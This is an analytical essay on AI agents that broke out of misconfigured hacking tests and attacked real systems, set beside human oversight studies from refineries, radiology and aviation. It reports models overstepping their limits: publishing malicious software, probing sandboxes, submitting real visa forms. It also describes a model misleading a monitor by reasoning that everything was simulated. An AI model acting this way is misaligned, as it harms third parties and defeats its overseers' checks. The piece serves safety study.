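Anthropic lists several checks that could have caught the problem: testing every route to the internet before the runs began, watching the logs as they came in, and reading transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards.

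In the Opus 4.6 run, the model recognised that it could no longer reach its target and issued a command to abandon the task. The command failed because Anthropic had also misconfigured the software that ran the test. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. If the command had worked, the run would probably have ended before the model reached anyone else's systems.

Nobody noticed any of this for months. Anthropic did not find the January Opus 4.6 run until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In the other cases, the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions either. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do.

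On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, only because of this disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. However, the review of 141,006 runs relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, a testing organisation that Anthropic had asked to investigate. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

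In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. An alignment failure, or misalignment, is behaviour by the model that its developers and users would not endorse. Anthropic reasoned that people had told the models there was no internet and asked them to attack something, so the models, "arguably reasonably", took real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

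The July account included evidence against this view. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was not. Anthropic thought a human contestant who had to go to the same lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. On the two questions raised by the Amazon case, correct settings would have prevented the harm, but a person in the same position would probably not have done the same.

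### Rerunning the models with different evidence

The July explanation depended on what the models believed, which Anthropic had inferred from the reasoning they write out as they work. Anthropic admitted in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

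Anthropic's researchers could test these ideas by returning to any point in an AI model's run, changing what the model had just seen, and letting it continue many times. Accident investigators usually can't run this kind of test. For example, they can't repeat the Lion Air flight with a clearer warning to see whether the crew responds differently.

Anthropic also compared how Mythos 5 read the same evidence during the run and outside it. It took the results of the model's actions during the incident, such as responses from websites, and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model that knew nothing about the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. Anthropic found that during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described only about 1% as signs of the real internet, had treated 72% as part of the simulation, and had not addressed the question for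 the rest.

That gap overstates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked during the run. The copies also had not been told that they were in a simulation. A model that has been told this and trusts its instructions should need more convincing that the situation is real.

Still, the prompt becomes a weaker excuse as the evidence builds up. Suppose the prompt leads a model to assign a 99% probability that everything it encounters is simulated. One clue that is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation should lower that probability to about 96%. Five such clues, if they are unrelated, should lower it to about 9%.

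Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the run at many points to ask the model about this. Soon after it decided to publish the malicious software, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did, although the rate partly recovered near the end. It admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13%).

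The clearest result came when the researchers added signs that the internet was real just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the test in about 45% of reruns either way. If a mistaken belief had been driving its behaviour, weakening that belief should have made the behaviour less common.

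Telling the model plainly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route. In 22% of those reruns, it instead looked for a simulated way to publish the software, which is arguably what the exercise asked for. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect soon weakened. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in only 40% when three of its own steps came in between.

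Opus 4.7 had a different fault. When the researchers asked, it usually said that the company was real, but in 75% of answers it also said it had permission to be there. Evidence that the company was real therefore reduced the share of reruns in which the model engaged with the site only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read the site without changing anything. A note from the test's operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. The model respected clear limits on its authority, but it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

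The research model's decision to stop had been the main encouraging sign in July. When the researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether that assumption holds, and says the model might have carried on indefinitely.

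The researchers added an instruction saying that the research model could end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. The model then abandoned the task every time, within four steps of discovering that its target had gone.

Anthropic lists several limits to these experiments. The models' answers changed with the wording of the questions. The edited runs were artificial, and they still contained the model's earlier actions, which may have led it to continue in the same direction. Other AI models classified most of the results, and people could not check them all. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. It also used tools designed to interpret a model's internal activity. These gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but they can produce false explanations. Anthropic has not yet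 studied the Opus 4.6 run in the same depth. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Whatever Mythos 5 believed, the added evidence made little difference to its behaviour, which was much the same when its output stated that the target might be real.

### How often it happens in a replica

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model would do this, so the researchers simulated the situation. They set a badly configured exercise, with no solution inside the rules, on an imitation internet. Mythos 5 did at least one severely harmful thing, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

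The newer models did better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but this test does not show steady progress, because two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, had rates of 21% and 22%. Mythos 5 did unusually badly. Anthropic warns against using the figures to rank the models precisely.

The rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often a model in ordinary use is given an impossible task with unclear limits. A more serious difficulty is that in every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Attacking an imitation internet does no harm, and the behaviour is worrying mainly because Mythos 5 had described the real internet the same way.

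The six runs found in July amount to about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, but that total presumably includes many runs in which the model solved the exercise or never came across the open connection. A more useful rate would count only runs in which the model had reached the real internet and had no legitimate way left to finish. Anthropic doesn't give that figure in either of its accounts.

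The behaviour also appeared outside hacking exercises. The researchers gave the models ordinary software tasks that required probing or breaking out of a simulated test environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. On these tasks, the newer models did better than all the older ones.

### A decision made in training

Anthropic looked for the cause of the biased reasoning in how it had trained its models. It found no single cause, but identified a decision it now regrets.

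Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks that it could not legitimately complete, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The company had some weak evidence that this training made the model lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable. That version did slightly worse in tests for misalignment, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen before, so the company chose it.

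In September, Anthropic called leaving out the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and said it had probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In an experiment that supports this, researchers started from the same partly trained model and trained a version with more exercises of this kind. It averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

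Training in simulations may also have contributed. Models do much of their training in imitation websites and applications, so they may learn to assume that anything doubtful is a simulation. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the environment was not real. This was true in training, and the acts did no damage there.

The explanation based on the model's behaviour therefore also involves a human decision, because Anthropic created a latent condition when it chose the more usable version.

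### Evidence from other tests

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that in July the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access during security tests, and the agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. The tests show that agents can behave this way even when their internet access is not accidental. The testers had switched off some safeguards, so the result is not a failure rate for AI products.

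One of those runs involved Mythos 5, and later analysis of it makes Anthropic's September findings look somewhat optimistic. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the institute found the model continued after learning that its target was a real person with no part in the test. In Anthropic's experiments, a plain statement that the system was real had mostly stopped it. When Anthropic replayed the British run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

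In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases from tests in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Nobody processed them. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes another model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while performing sample tasks on web pages. The police system flagged the tip as spam.

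In September, Anthropic said the behaviour in the four break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were much less serious, so they don't contradict this. But the visa applications followed a similar pattern, because the intended task had broken and the model carried on with a real system instead.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

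### What blaming the setting leaves out

This kind of harm requires both an opening and a model that goes through it. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. An explanation based only on the opening can be true, but readers may conclude from it that closing the connection solves the problem, even though the model will still behave the same way wherever people use it next.

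To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose wrong settings expose ten test runs a year to the internet, and the model does harm in eight of them. If the company closes nine of the ten openings, it can expect roughly one harmful run a year. Suppose also that customers using the same model create 1,000 similar openings through their own mistakes. The model would do harm in 800 of those cases, whereas a model that did harm three times in ten would do so in 300. The real rates are surely much lower, partly because released models have filters, but repairing the test environment would still not protect customers.

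An explanation also determines what people examine next. If Anthropic had blamed only the open connection, it would have had little reason to test whether the model's reasoning could mislead other safeguards. In September, it tested an AI monitor that reads transcripts after a run and flags reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The monitor had relied on the model's own account, much as the nurse at UCSF relied on the earlier approvals.

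The open connection was one of several faults in the tests. The exit command in the Opus 4.6 run also failed because of a wrong setting, and the practice visa form did not load. Organisations that run thousands of tests will keep making mistakes like these, so it matters what the model does when one occurs.

A good reply to this argument is that people can check whether a machine reaches the internet and disconnect it, whereas Anthropic describes training extremely powerful models to behave reliably as an unsolved problem. Companies test models before release because they do not yet know how the models will behave, so a test environment has to contain a model even if it behaves as badly as it can. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reported that the July disclosure raised further questions about whether isolation was strong enough, which was a sensible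 first question. Anthropic found that the filters on its released products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

People shaped much of the behaviour too. They told the models to attack, gave them false information, set no limits and left some of them with an impossible task. When the researchers corrected one of these faults, the models often stopped.

Blaming the machine can hide risks as well. Alspach also wrote that the models "managed to escape", but Anthropic had described an open connection to the internet and no deliberate attempt to get out. Readers who picture an escape may not ask why two companies failed to notice the connection for months.

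The reply is right that isolation should come first, but its defence of the July explanation is stronger for some models than for others. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, and a working quit command would probably have prevented the harm. Opus 4.7 obeyed a clear prohibition when given one, and its prompt should have included one, but the model should also have asked whose system it was entering. Mythos 5 is much harder to excuse, because it hardly changed its actions in response to strong signs that it was on the real internet, even though those signs changed what it wrote. An explanation that covered only the wrong setting would have hidden this serious fault.

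### How US guidance defines control incidents

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance under which an event can count as a failure of control even if a person's mistake made it possible. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits the operator set for its task or for human oversight.

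The limits may be explicit or implicit. If an attacker tricks an agent into an action, the agencies treat that action as instructed and would therefore not regard it as the main cause of a control incident. Their examples include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error".

The four Anthropic incidents would probably qualify. The Opus 4.7 runs are the most debatable, because the prompt instructed the model to attack but set no boundaries. The model broke a limit only if the unstated rule against attacking third parties during a security test counts as one. Most people would take that rule for granted, and the word "implicit" seems to cover it.

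The agencies also define a control near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An open connection that staff found before any model used it would presumably count, whereas the grid statistics do not count a dormant relay setting.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that organisations keep time-stamped, tamper-evident logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions and written reasoning, including actions that safeguards blocked. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps should come from a different family than the one under investigation. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its wider scan picked out, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected both the behaviour and the search for it.

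The agencies want voluntary reports to the government to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems it compromised. Eurasia Review's article proposes that such reports also separate what investigators observed from what they think the agent intended. In July, Anthropic stated as fact that Claude "believed" the real systems were part of the simulation. Under this proposal, it would have reported what Claude wrote and labelled the belief a hypothesis.

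## The argument that oversight must grow with capability

The usual argument that human oversight must grow as AI systems become more capable is that these systems now produce far more than people can read. For example, Anthropic used AI to scan about 481 million transcripts for more cases like its four test intrusions. A person spending 30 seconds on each transcript would have needed about 500,000 eight-hour shifts.

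### The argument in steps

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A more capable system can act faster, on more things and with larger consequences.
2. A person can carefully check only a limited number of actions in an hour, and that number does not rise with the system's capability.
3. If the overseers and their methods stay the same, they will therefore cover a shrinking share of the risk.

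A system can act fast and have large consequences without being clever. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes two failures of ordinary software. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

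Neither program was especially capable, but both had a lot of authority. The first premise therefore depends partly on how much authority people give a system. They usually give more authority to more capable systems, but not always. Anthropic's figures for its programming agent suggested that users gave it less autonomy than it could handle.

Greater capability also makes each check harder. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, someone overseeing an older AI system usually had to judge a single prediction or risk score. A chatbot writes long answers that may have no single correct version to compare them with, and an agent also produces plans, commands and results that depend on one another. A person may therefore be able to check fewer actions in an hour as the system improves.

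The conclusion is about the share of the risk that people cover, not the total harm. A system could become so reliable that its unchecked actions do less harm than before, even if people check a smaller share of them. Whether oversight must grow depends on how quickly reliability improves compared with how quickly the actions increase in number and consequence.

### Three ways for oversight to grow

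If an agent takes twice as many actions, a company can keep checking the same share of them by hiring twice as many reviewers.

It can also review more strictly where the stakes are higher, as a bank does when it requires a second signature only for large payments. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report co-written by staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, proposes deciding how much checking an agent needs by how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and what tools and memory the agent has. Transferring money or deleting records would need strong controls, while scheduling a meeting would need few.

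This approach relies on somebody sorting the actions correctly. The change that caused the Optus outage skipped a deeper review because Nokia had labelled it "no impact". Partnership on AI counts work in an isolated test environment as reversible. That is normally sensible, but Anthropic and Irregular mistakenly thought their hacking tests were isolated.

The remaining option is to change the kind of oversight by limiting the system's authority. An agent that has no permission to delete live data does not need a reviewer to watch for deletions. People still oversee the agent, but mostly beforehand, when they choose its limits. But limits can block useful work, and a badly chosen one may go unnoticed for years, as the relay setting at Niagara did.

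Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, hiring more reviewers improves oversight only if they prevent more harm. People who run oil refineries have long experience of how much one person can handle.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

A refinery operator sits at a console and responds to alarms, each of which is supposed to mean that a person must act. Widely used targets for the number of alarms come from Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body set up by companies that own industrial plants, and from the International Society of Automation (ISA) standard ISA-18.2.

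| Measure for one operator | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | About 1 alarm every 10 minutes, or 144 a day |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time in flood, over at least 30 days | Less than about 1% |
| After a serious disturbance (EEMUA) | 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes is "hard to cope with", and more than 100 is "definitely excessive" |

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that the target is one alarm every ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the plant respond before dealing with the next alarm. The guidance adds that smaller plants and other industries may need different figures, so these are working rules, not fixed limits of the human mind. The publications that quote these figures also predate the 2024 edition of EEMUA's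 guide, *Alarm Systems*.

Many plants have greatly exceeded the targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation, compared with the recommended 144. It also describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300–400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

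But the targets are achievable. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants and found that about a third met the EEMUA target in normal operation.

### The alarm flood at Toledo

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists 3,712 alarms at one console in the 12 hours before the fire, an average of one every 12 seconds. One person normally staffed that console. It received at least ten alarms in all but two of the day's ten-minute periods.

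A leak that morning had forced an emergency shutdown of one unit, and the disturbance spread to others. At 5:41 p.m., a board operator, who controls the plant from a console, opened a valve to relieve a vessel that was filling up. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, to a gas plant that the refinery was bypassing. The naphtha overflowed into a drum that normally held fuel gas.

The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. It was colour-coded as high priority, but the console received 55 alarms over the next seven minutes, and a board operator did not radio the workers outside until 6:17. The two brothers opened valves on the drum and released its contents onto the ground. The vapour caught fire at 6:46.

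The most frequent alarm might have helped the control room find where the liquid was coming from, because it signaled a high flow from the gas plant to the drum. It sounded 22 times in one minute at 6:30, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04. In the last hour and a quarter before the fire, six alarms accounted for nearly half of the 765 that sounded. A short delay before each repeat would have removed many of these repeats without hiding any information.

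People made serious errors. A board operator sent naphtha to a plant that could not take it and temporarily silenced two alarms that showed the plant filling up. The brothers drained the drum onto the ground, although a refinery procedure prohibited this. But the refinery had no instructions for handling a high level in that drum. The drum had overfilled by the same route in 2019, and the investigation that followed led to no engineered protection. CSB concluded that the alarm flood contributed to the deaths by overwhelming the board operators.

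More staff would not have solved the problem. The console received 281 alarms in the worst ten minutes of that evening. Keeping each person to ten alarms or fewer in that time would have taken 29 operators, all trying to control the same connected equipment.

The refinery had also met the ISA targets in most months of 2022. An operator can be in alarm flood for 1% of the time, or 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, and still be within the guideline, even if all those hours fall in one shift. Oversight can therefore look adequate on average and fail when someone most needs it. CSB asked ISA to add targets for individual floods. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that ISA intended to do so but had not yet finished. The refinery now measures floods every day and follows up when a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, according to a later CSB summary.

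Several other changes after the fire reduced the need for anyone to notice an alarm. The drum now drains automatically to a safe vessel. A stop limits authority over the naphtha valve by preventing it from opening beyond 41%, no matter how many alarms are sounding. This cuts the maximum flow to the gas plant from an estimated 30,000 barrels a day to about 10,000.

### How people miss what they are checking for

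Laboratory experiments show that people can also miss things when they have plenty of time. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students did monitoring tasks in a basic flight simulator. Half had only the instruments, while the other half also had a computer that monitored the instruments and signaled when to act, usually but not always correctly.

A few times, the computer failed to report an event that the instruments showed. Students with the computer responded to about 59% of these events, compared with about 97% for students without it. When the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the results as a concern for designers of modern cockpits. Professional pilots might do better or worse than these student volunteers.

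A related study, *Automation*, found that such an aid also helped people do modestly better whenever it worked properly. Suppose people with the aid respond to 99% of the events it reports and 59% of those it misses, while people without it respond to 97% of all events. The aid then does more good than harm as long as it misses fewer than one event in 20. An organisation can therefore reasonably choose the aid even if it expects its staff to be poor at catching the aid's mistakes.

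A different problem is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial images of baggage. When half the images contained a target, the volunteers missed about 7% of the targets. When only one image in 100 did, they missed about 30%. This is partly because people who nearly always answer "no" start to answer too quickly.

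The vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited used brief signals. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, by contrast, stays in view until the person moves on. An approval request usually waits in the same way, so rarity could affect approvals even when nobody is rushing the reviewer.

The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. Its radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 scans in a session where half the scans showed cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. They knew that session was a study, which may have made them more careful, but the difference is large.

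Researchers have had little success correcting this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one increased detection of rare targets, by inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) still calls the problem "particularly stubborn".

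These experiments do not directly measure how well people review AI agents. Reading a command differs from searching an X-ray, and a reviewer may be able to test the command first. But dangerous commands are also rare, and reviewers nearly always give the same answer.

### People checking AI

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists, in four groups of three, to check how an AI model had graded two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer.

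Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to award points wrongly. This is only weak evidence for directing reviewers to doubtful cases, because the workshops recorded opinions and did not compare how many errors each approach caught.

In Anthropic's figures, which are still the best for AI agents in everyday use, users approved 97% of single actions but rejected 39% of plans. Like hospital override rates, these figures do not measure how many dangerous requests people catch.

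The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people should review plans instead of individual commands. A plan is shorter than the list of commands, and the reviewer can see what the commands are supposed to achieve together. But Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Approving a plan is adequate oversight only if something else prevents the agent from departing from it.

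Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that careless approvals affect future systems. Developers often train AI models on human feedback. If they treat approvals as evidence of good behaviour, a model could learn to repeat actions that nobody properly checked.

### What happens when the workload grows tenfold

The effect of each kind of oversight is easier to compare with invented numbers. Suppose a company's AI agents take 20,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check one. Checking them all takes:

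20,000 × 30 seconds = 600,000 seconds, or about 167 hours

That is about 21 eight-hour shifts. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions, they stop 16 and miss 4.

The company then expands its use of agents to 200,000 actions a day. The proportion of harmful actions stays the same, so there are now 200. With the same 21 shifts, the reviewers can check only a tenth of the actions. If they choose that tenth at random, it will contain about 20 harmful actions. They will catch 16 of these and miss 4. The 180 that nobody checks will also go through, so 184 harmful actions get past the reviewers.

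If the company can sort the actions so that the reviewed tenth holds 90% of the harmful ones, the reviewers will see 180 harmful actions, catch 144 and miss 36. The other 20 go unreviewed, so the total missed is 56.

The table adds two possibilities. In the first, the company hires enough people to check every action. In the second, it limits the agents' permissions so that 180 of the 200 harmful actions become impossible, and its existing staff review the tenth of actions that contains 18 of the remaining 20.

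| Daily actions | Oversight | Shifts | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Check everything | 21 | 4 |
| 200,000 | Check a random tenth | 21 | 184 |
| 200,000 | Check a tenth that holds 90% of the harmful actions | 21 | 56 |
| 200,000 | Check everything | 209 | 40 |
| 200,000 | Limit permissions, then check a tenth that holds 90% of what remains | 21 | about 6 |

If harmful actions increase tenfold, hiring ten times as many reviewers keeps the share they miss at 20%, but the number missed rises from 4 to 40. To hold it at 4, the reviewers would have to catch 98% instead of 80%. Limiting permissions works much better in this example because it prevents harm without using the reviewers' time. This assumes the company can block 90% of the harmful actions. It might manage that for deletions and payments, but probably not for something like misleading text, which an agent can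 produce with very few permissions.

The 80% detection rate is also generous. Harmful actions make up only one in 1,000 at the start, so they are much rarer than the targets in the baggage experiment, where people missed 30%. Sorting the actions also helps here by raising the proportion of harmful actions in the reviewed tenth to about one in 110. But limits that block most of the harmful actions lower that proportion to about one in 1,100, so reviewers may pay less attention. If their detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, the number missed would rise from about 6 to about 9, still far fewer than 56.

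False alarms are a further problem. If reviewers check 20,000 actions and wrongly stop 1% of the harmless ones, they will stop about 200 harmless actions while catching 16 harmful ones. The engineers waiting for those 200 will probably press the reviewers to approve more.

### More approvals can mean less scrutiny

Having a more capable system ask for permission more often can weaken oversight, though the argument is often taken to mean that it should. At UCSF, frequent unimportant medication alerts led staff to dismiss a serious one. Requiring a second approval may not help much either if the second person trusts the first.

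In the invented company, the 21 reviewers could try to look at all 200,000 actions, but they would have only three seconds for each. They would have to catch 72% of the harmful ones at that speed to miss only 56, as in the sorted review, which seems very unlikely for commands that take 30 seconds to understand. A quick look at everything might still be better than a careful look at a random tenth, because it would only have to catch more than 8% of the harmful actions, and some of those are obvious at a glance.

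This objection defeats the demand for more approvals, but not the argument as a whole. If people check less carefully as requests multiply, fixed oversight covers even less of the risk than the argument assumes. It is better to request approval less often and make each request worth reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest pausing deliberately at important points, training staff to recognise fatigue, and rotating them before their attention fades.

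Companies could also measure reviewers' attention, as the breast cancer study did, by slipping in cases whose correct answer they already know. For an AI agent, these could be fake requests that look harmful but do nothing if someone approves them. A company that added five each working day would have about 100 results after four weeks, enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 80% from those who catch 40%. The tests may not make people more careful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each scan. But the company would at least learn whether it could rely on its reviewers.

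### Reliable systems may need less review

A more capable system may also make fewer mistakes, and people normally supervise experts less closely than beginners. Waymo's cars rely mainly on their software to prevent crashes, and they crash less often than human drivers even though no remote assistant watches them continuously.

If the invented company's agents take 200,000 actions a day and reviewers check a random tenth, 92% of the harmful actions get through. To miss no more than the original 4 a day, the agents could take only about 4.3 harmful actions a day, or one in 46,000. They started at one in 1,000, so they would have to become about 46 times more reliable to make up for ten times as many actions. If they became only ten times more reliable, about 18 harmful actions a day would get through.

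An improvement of that size is possible, but the company would need evidence of it. If reviewers find no harmful actions in a random sample, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below three divided by the sample size. To show that the rate is below one in 46,000, the company would have to check about 138,000 actions and find no harmful ones. This would take the original reviewers about a week, even if they never missed a harmful action. A company could reasonably do this once and then cut back on routine review.

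The result would apply only to conditions like those in the sample. Anthropic's models did the most damage in an unusual situation, with a real internet connection and, in most cases, a task they could not finish. A week of normal work might not include such a situation. Each harmful action may also become more damaging. If each one does 100 times as much damage, and the agents take a tenth as many, the company still suffers ten times as much damage overall.

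Reliability therefore justifies fewer routine checks, but only for the kinds of work where the company has measured it. It is a weaker reason to remove limits or the ability to stop the system, which take little attention and protect against situations the measurements did not cover. With less practice, people may also lose the skill to step in, as Bainbridge warned, and in some industries the law requires a human supervisor anyway.

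### Automated reviewers

If people cannot check 200,000 actions, they can use another AI system that does not get tired and can work as fast as the agents. Partnership on AI recommends software that monitors an agent as it works and either stops it or alerts a person when something looks wrong. The organization acknowledges that this monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly adjusted software may overwhelm people with warnings or miss important failures.

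In the invented company, an automated reviewer could choose the 20,000 actions that people check. The figure of 56 missed actions depends on those 20,000 including 90% of the harmful ones. But the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model or the reviewer relies on what the agent writes, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

Suppose that half of the 200 harmful actions are of a kind that neither the agent nor the automated reviewer recognises as harmful. The reviewer will still pass 90 of the other 100 on to people, but only about 10 of the unrecognised ones, by chance. People will then see about 100 harmful actions and catch 80, so 120 will get through instead of 56. The number of warnings might look normal, so the company might not notice the problem.

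People can find such a blind spot if they also check some actions that the automated reviewer did not choose. The company could use 2,000 of its 20,000 daily checks for a random sample of those actions. People would find about one harmful action a week in the sample if the automated reviewer were working as intended, and about six if it had the blind spot. Within a few weeks, the company would learn that the reviewer was missing harmful actions and could see from the ones people had found what kind they were. This works only if people can recognise the harm. Where the agents' work has become too complicated for that, people will not find the harm through random sampling or with a larger staff, and the company will have to rely mainly on limiting what the agents may do.

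## Rules that tie human supervision to automation

A company that runs AI agents can mostly decide for itself how many people check their work. An airline has less choice, because European law requires at least two pilots on a large passenger aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Manufacturers want to relax this rule for part of the flight, and the regulator has told them that the change must not reduce safety. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to let people oversee high-risk AI systems and to match that oversight to the risk, but it sets no minimum amount.

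### The proposal for one pilot in the cruise

On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two stay at the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, a crew of two could take turns resting instead. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would leave to rest while the other flew alone. Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 to have large aircraft approved for this. Such flights might have begun as soon as 2027 or 2028.

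European guidance already lets a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during the cruise while a colleague flies, and then take 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would extend the time alone to as much as two and a half hours. Airbus argues that crews could "better organise their presence in the cockpit", and a pilot who had slept properly might be fresher for the landing. AviTrader also reports the argument that the most advanced airliners, such as the Airbus A350, would suit solo flying in the cruise because they exceed the minimum safety standards for certification.

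The financial case is less clear. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected no economic benefit under the present limits on pilots' working hours and found no sign of plans to change them. An airline would presumably save most if two pilots could fly a route that now needs three, which would probably require longer working hours.

### What happened in the simulators

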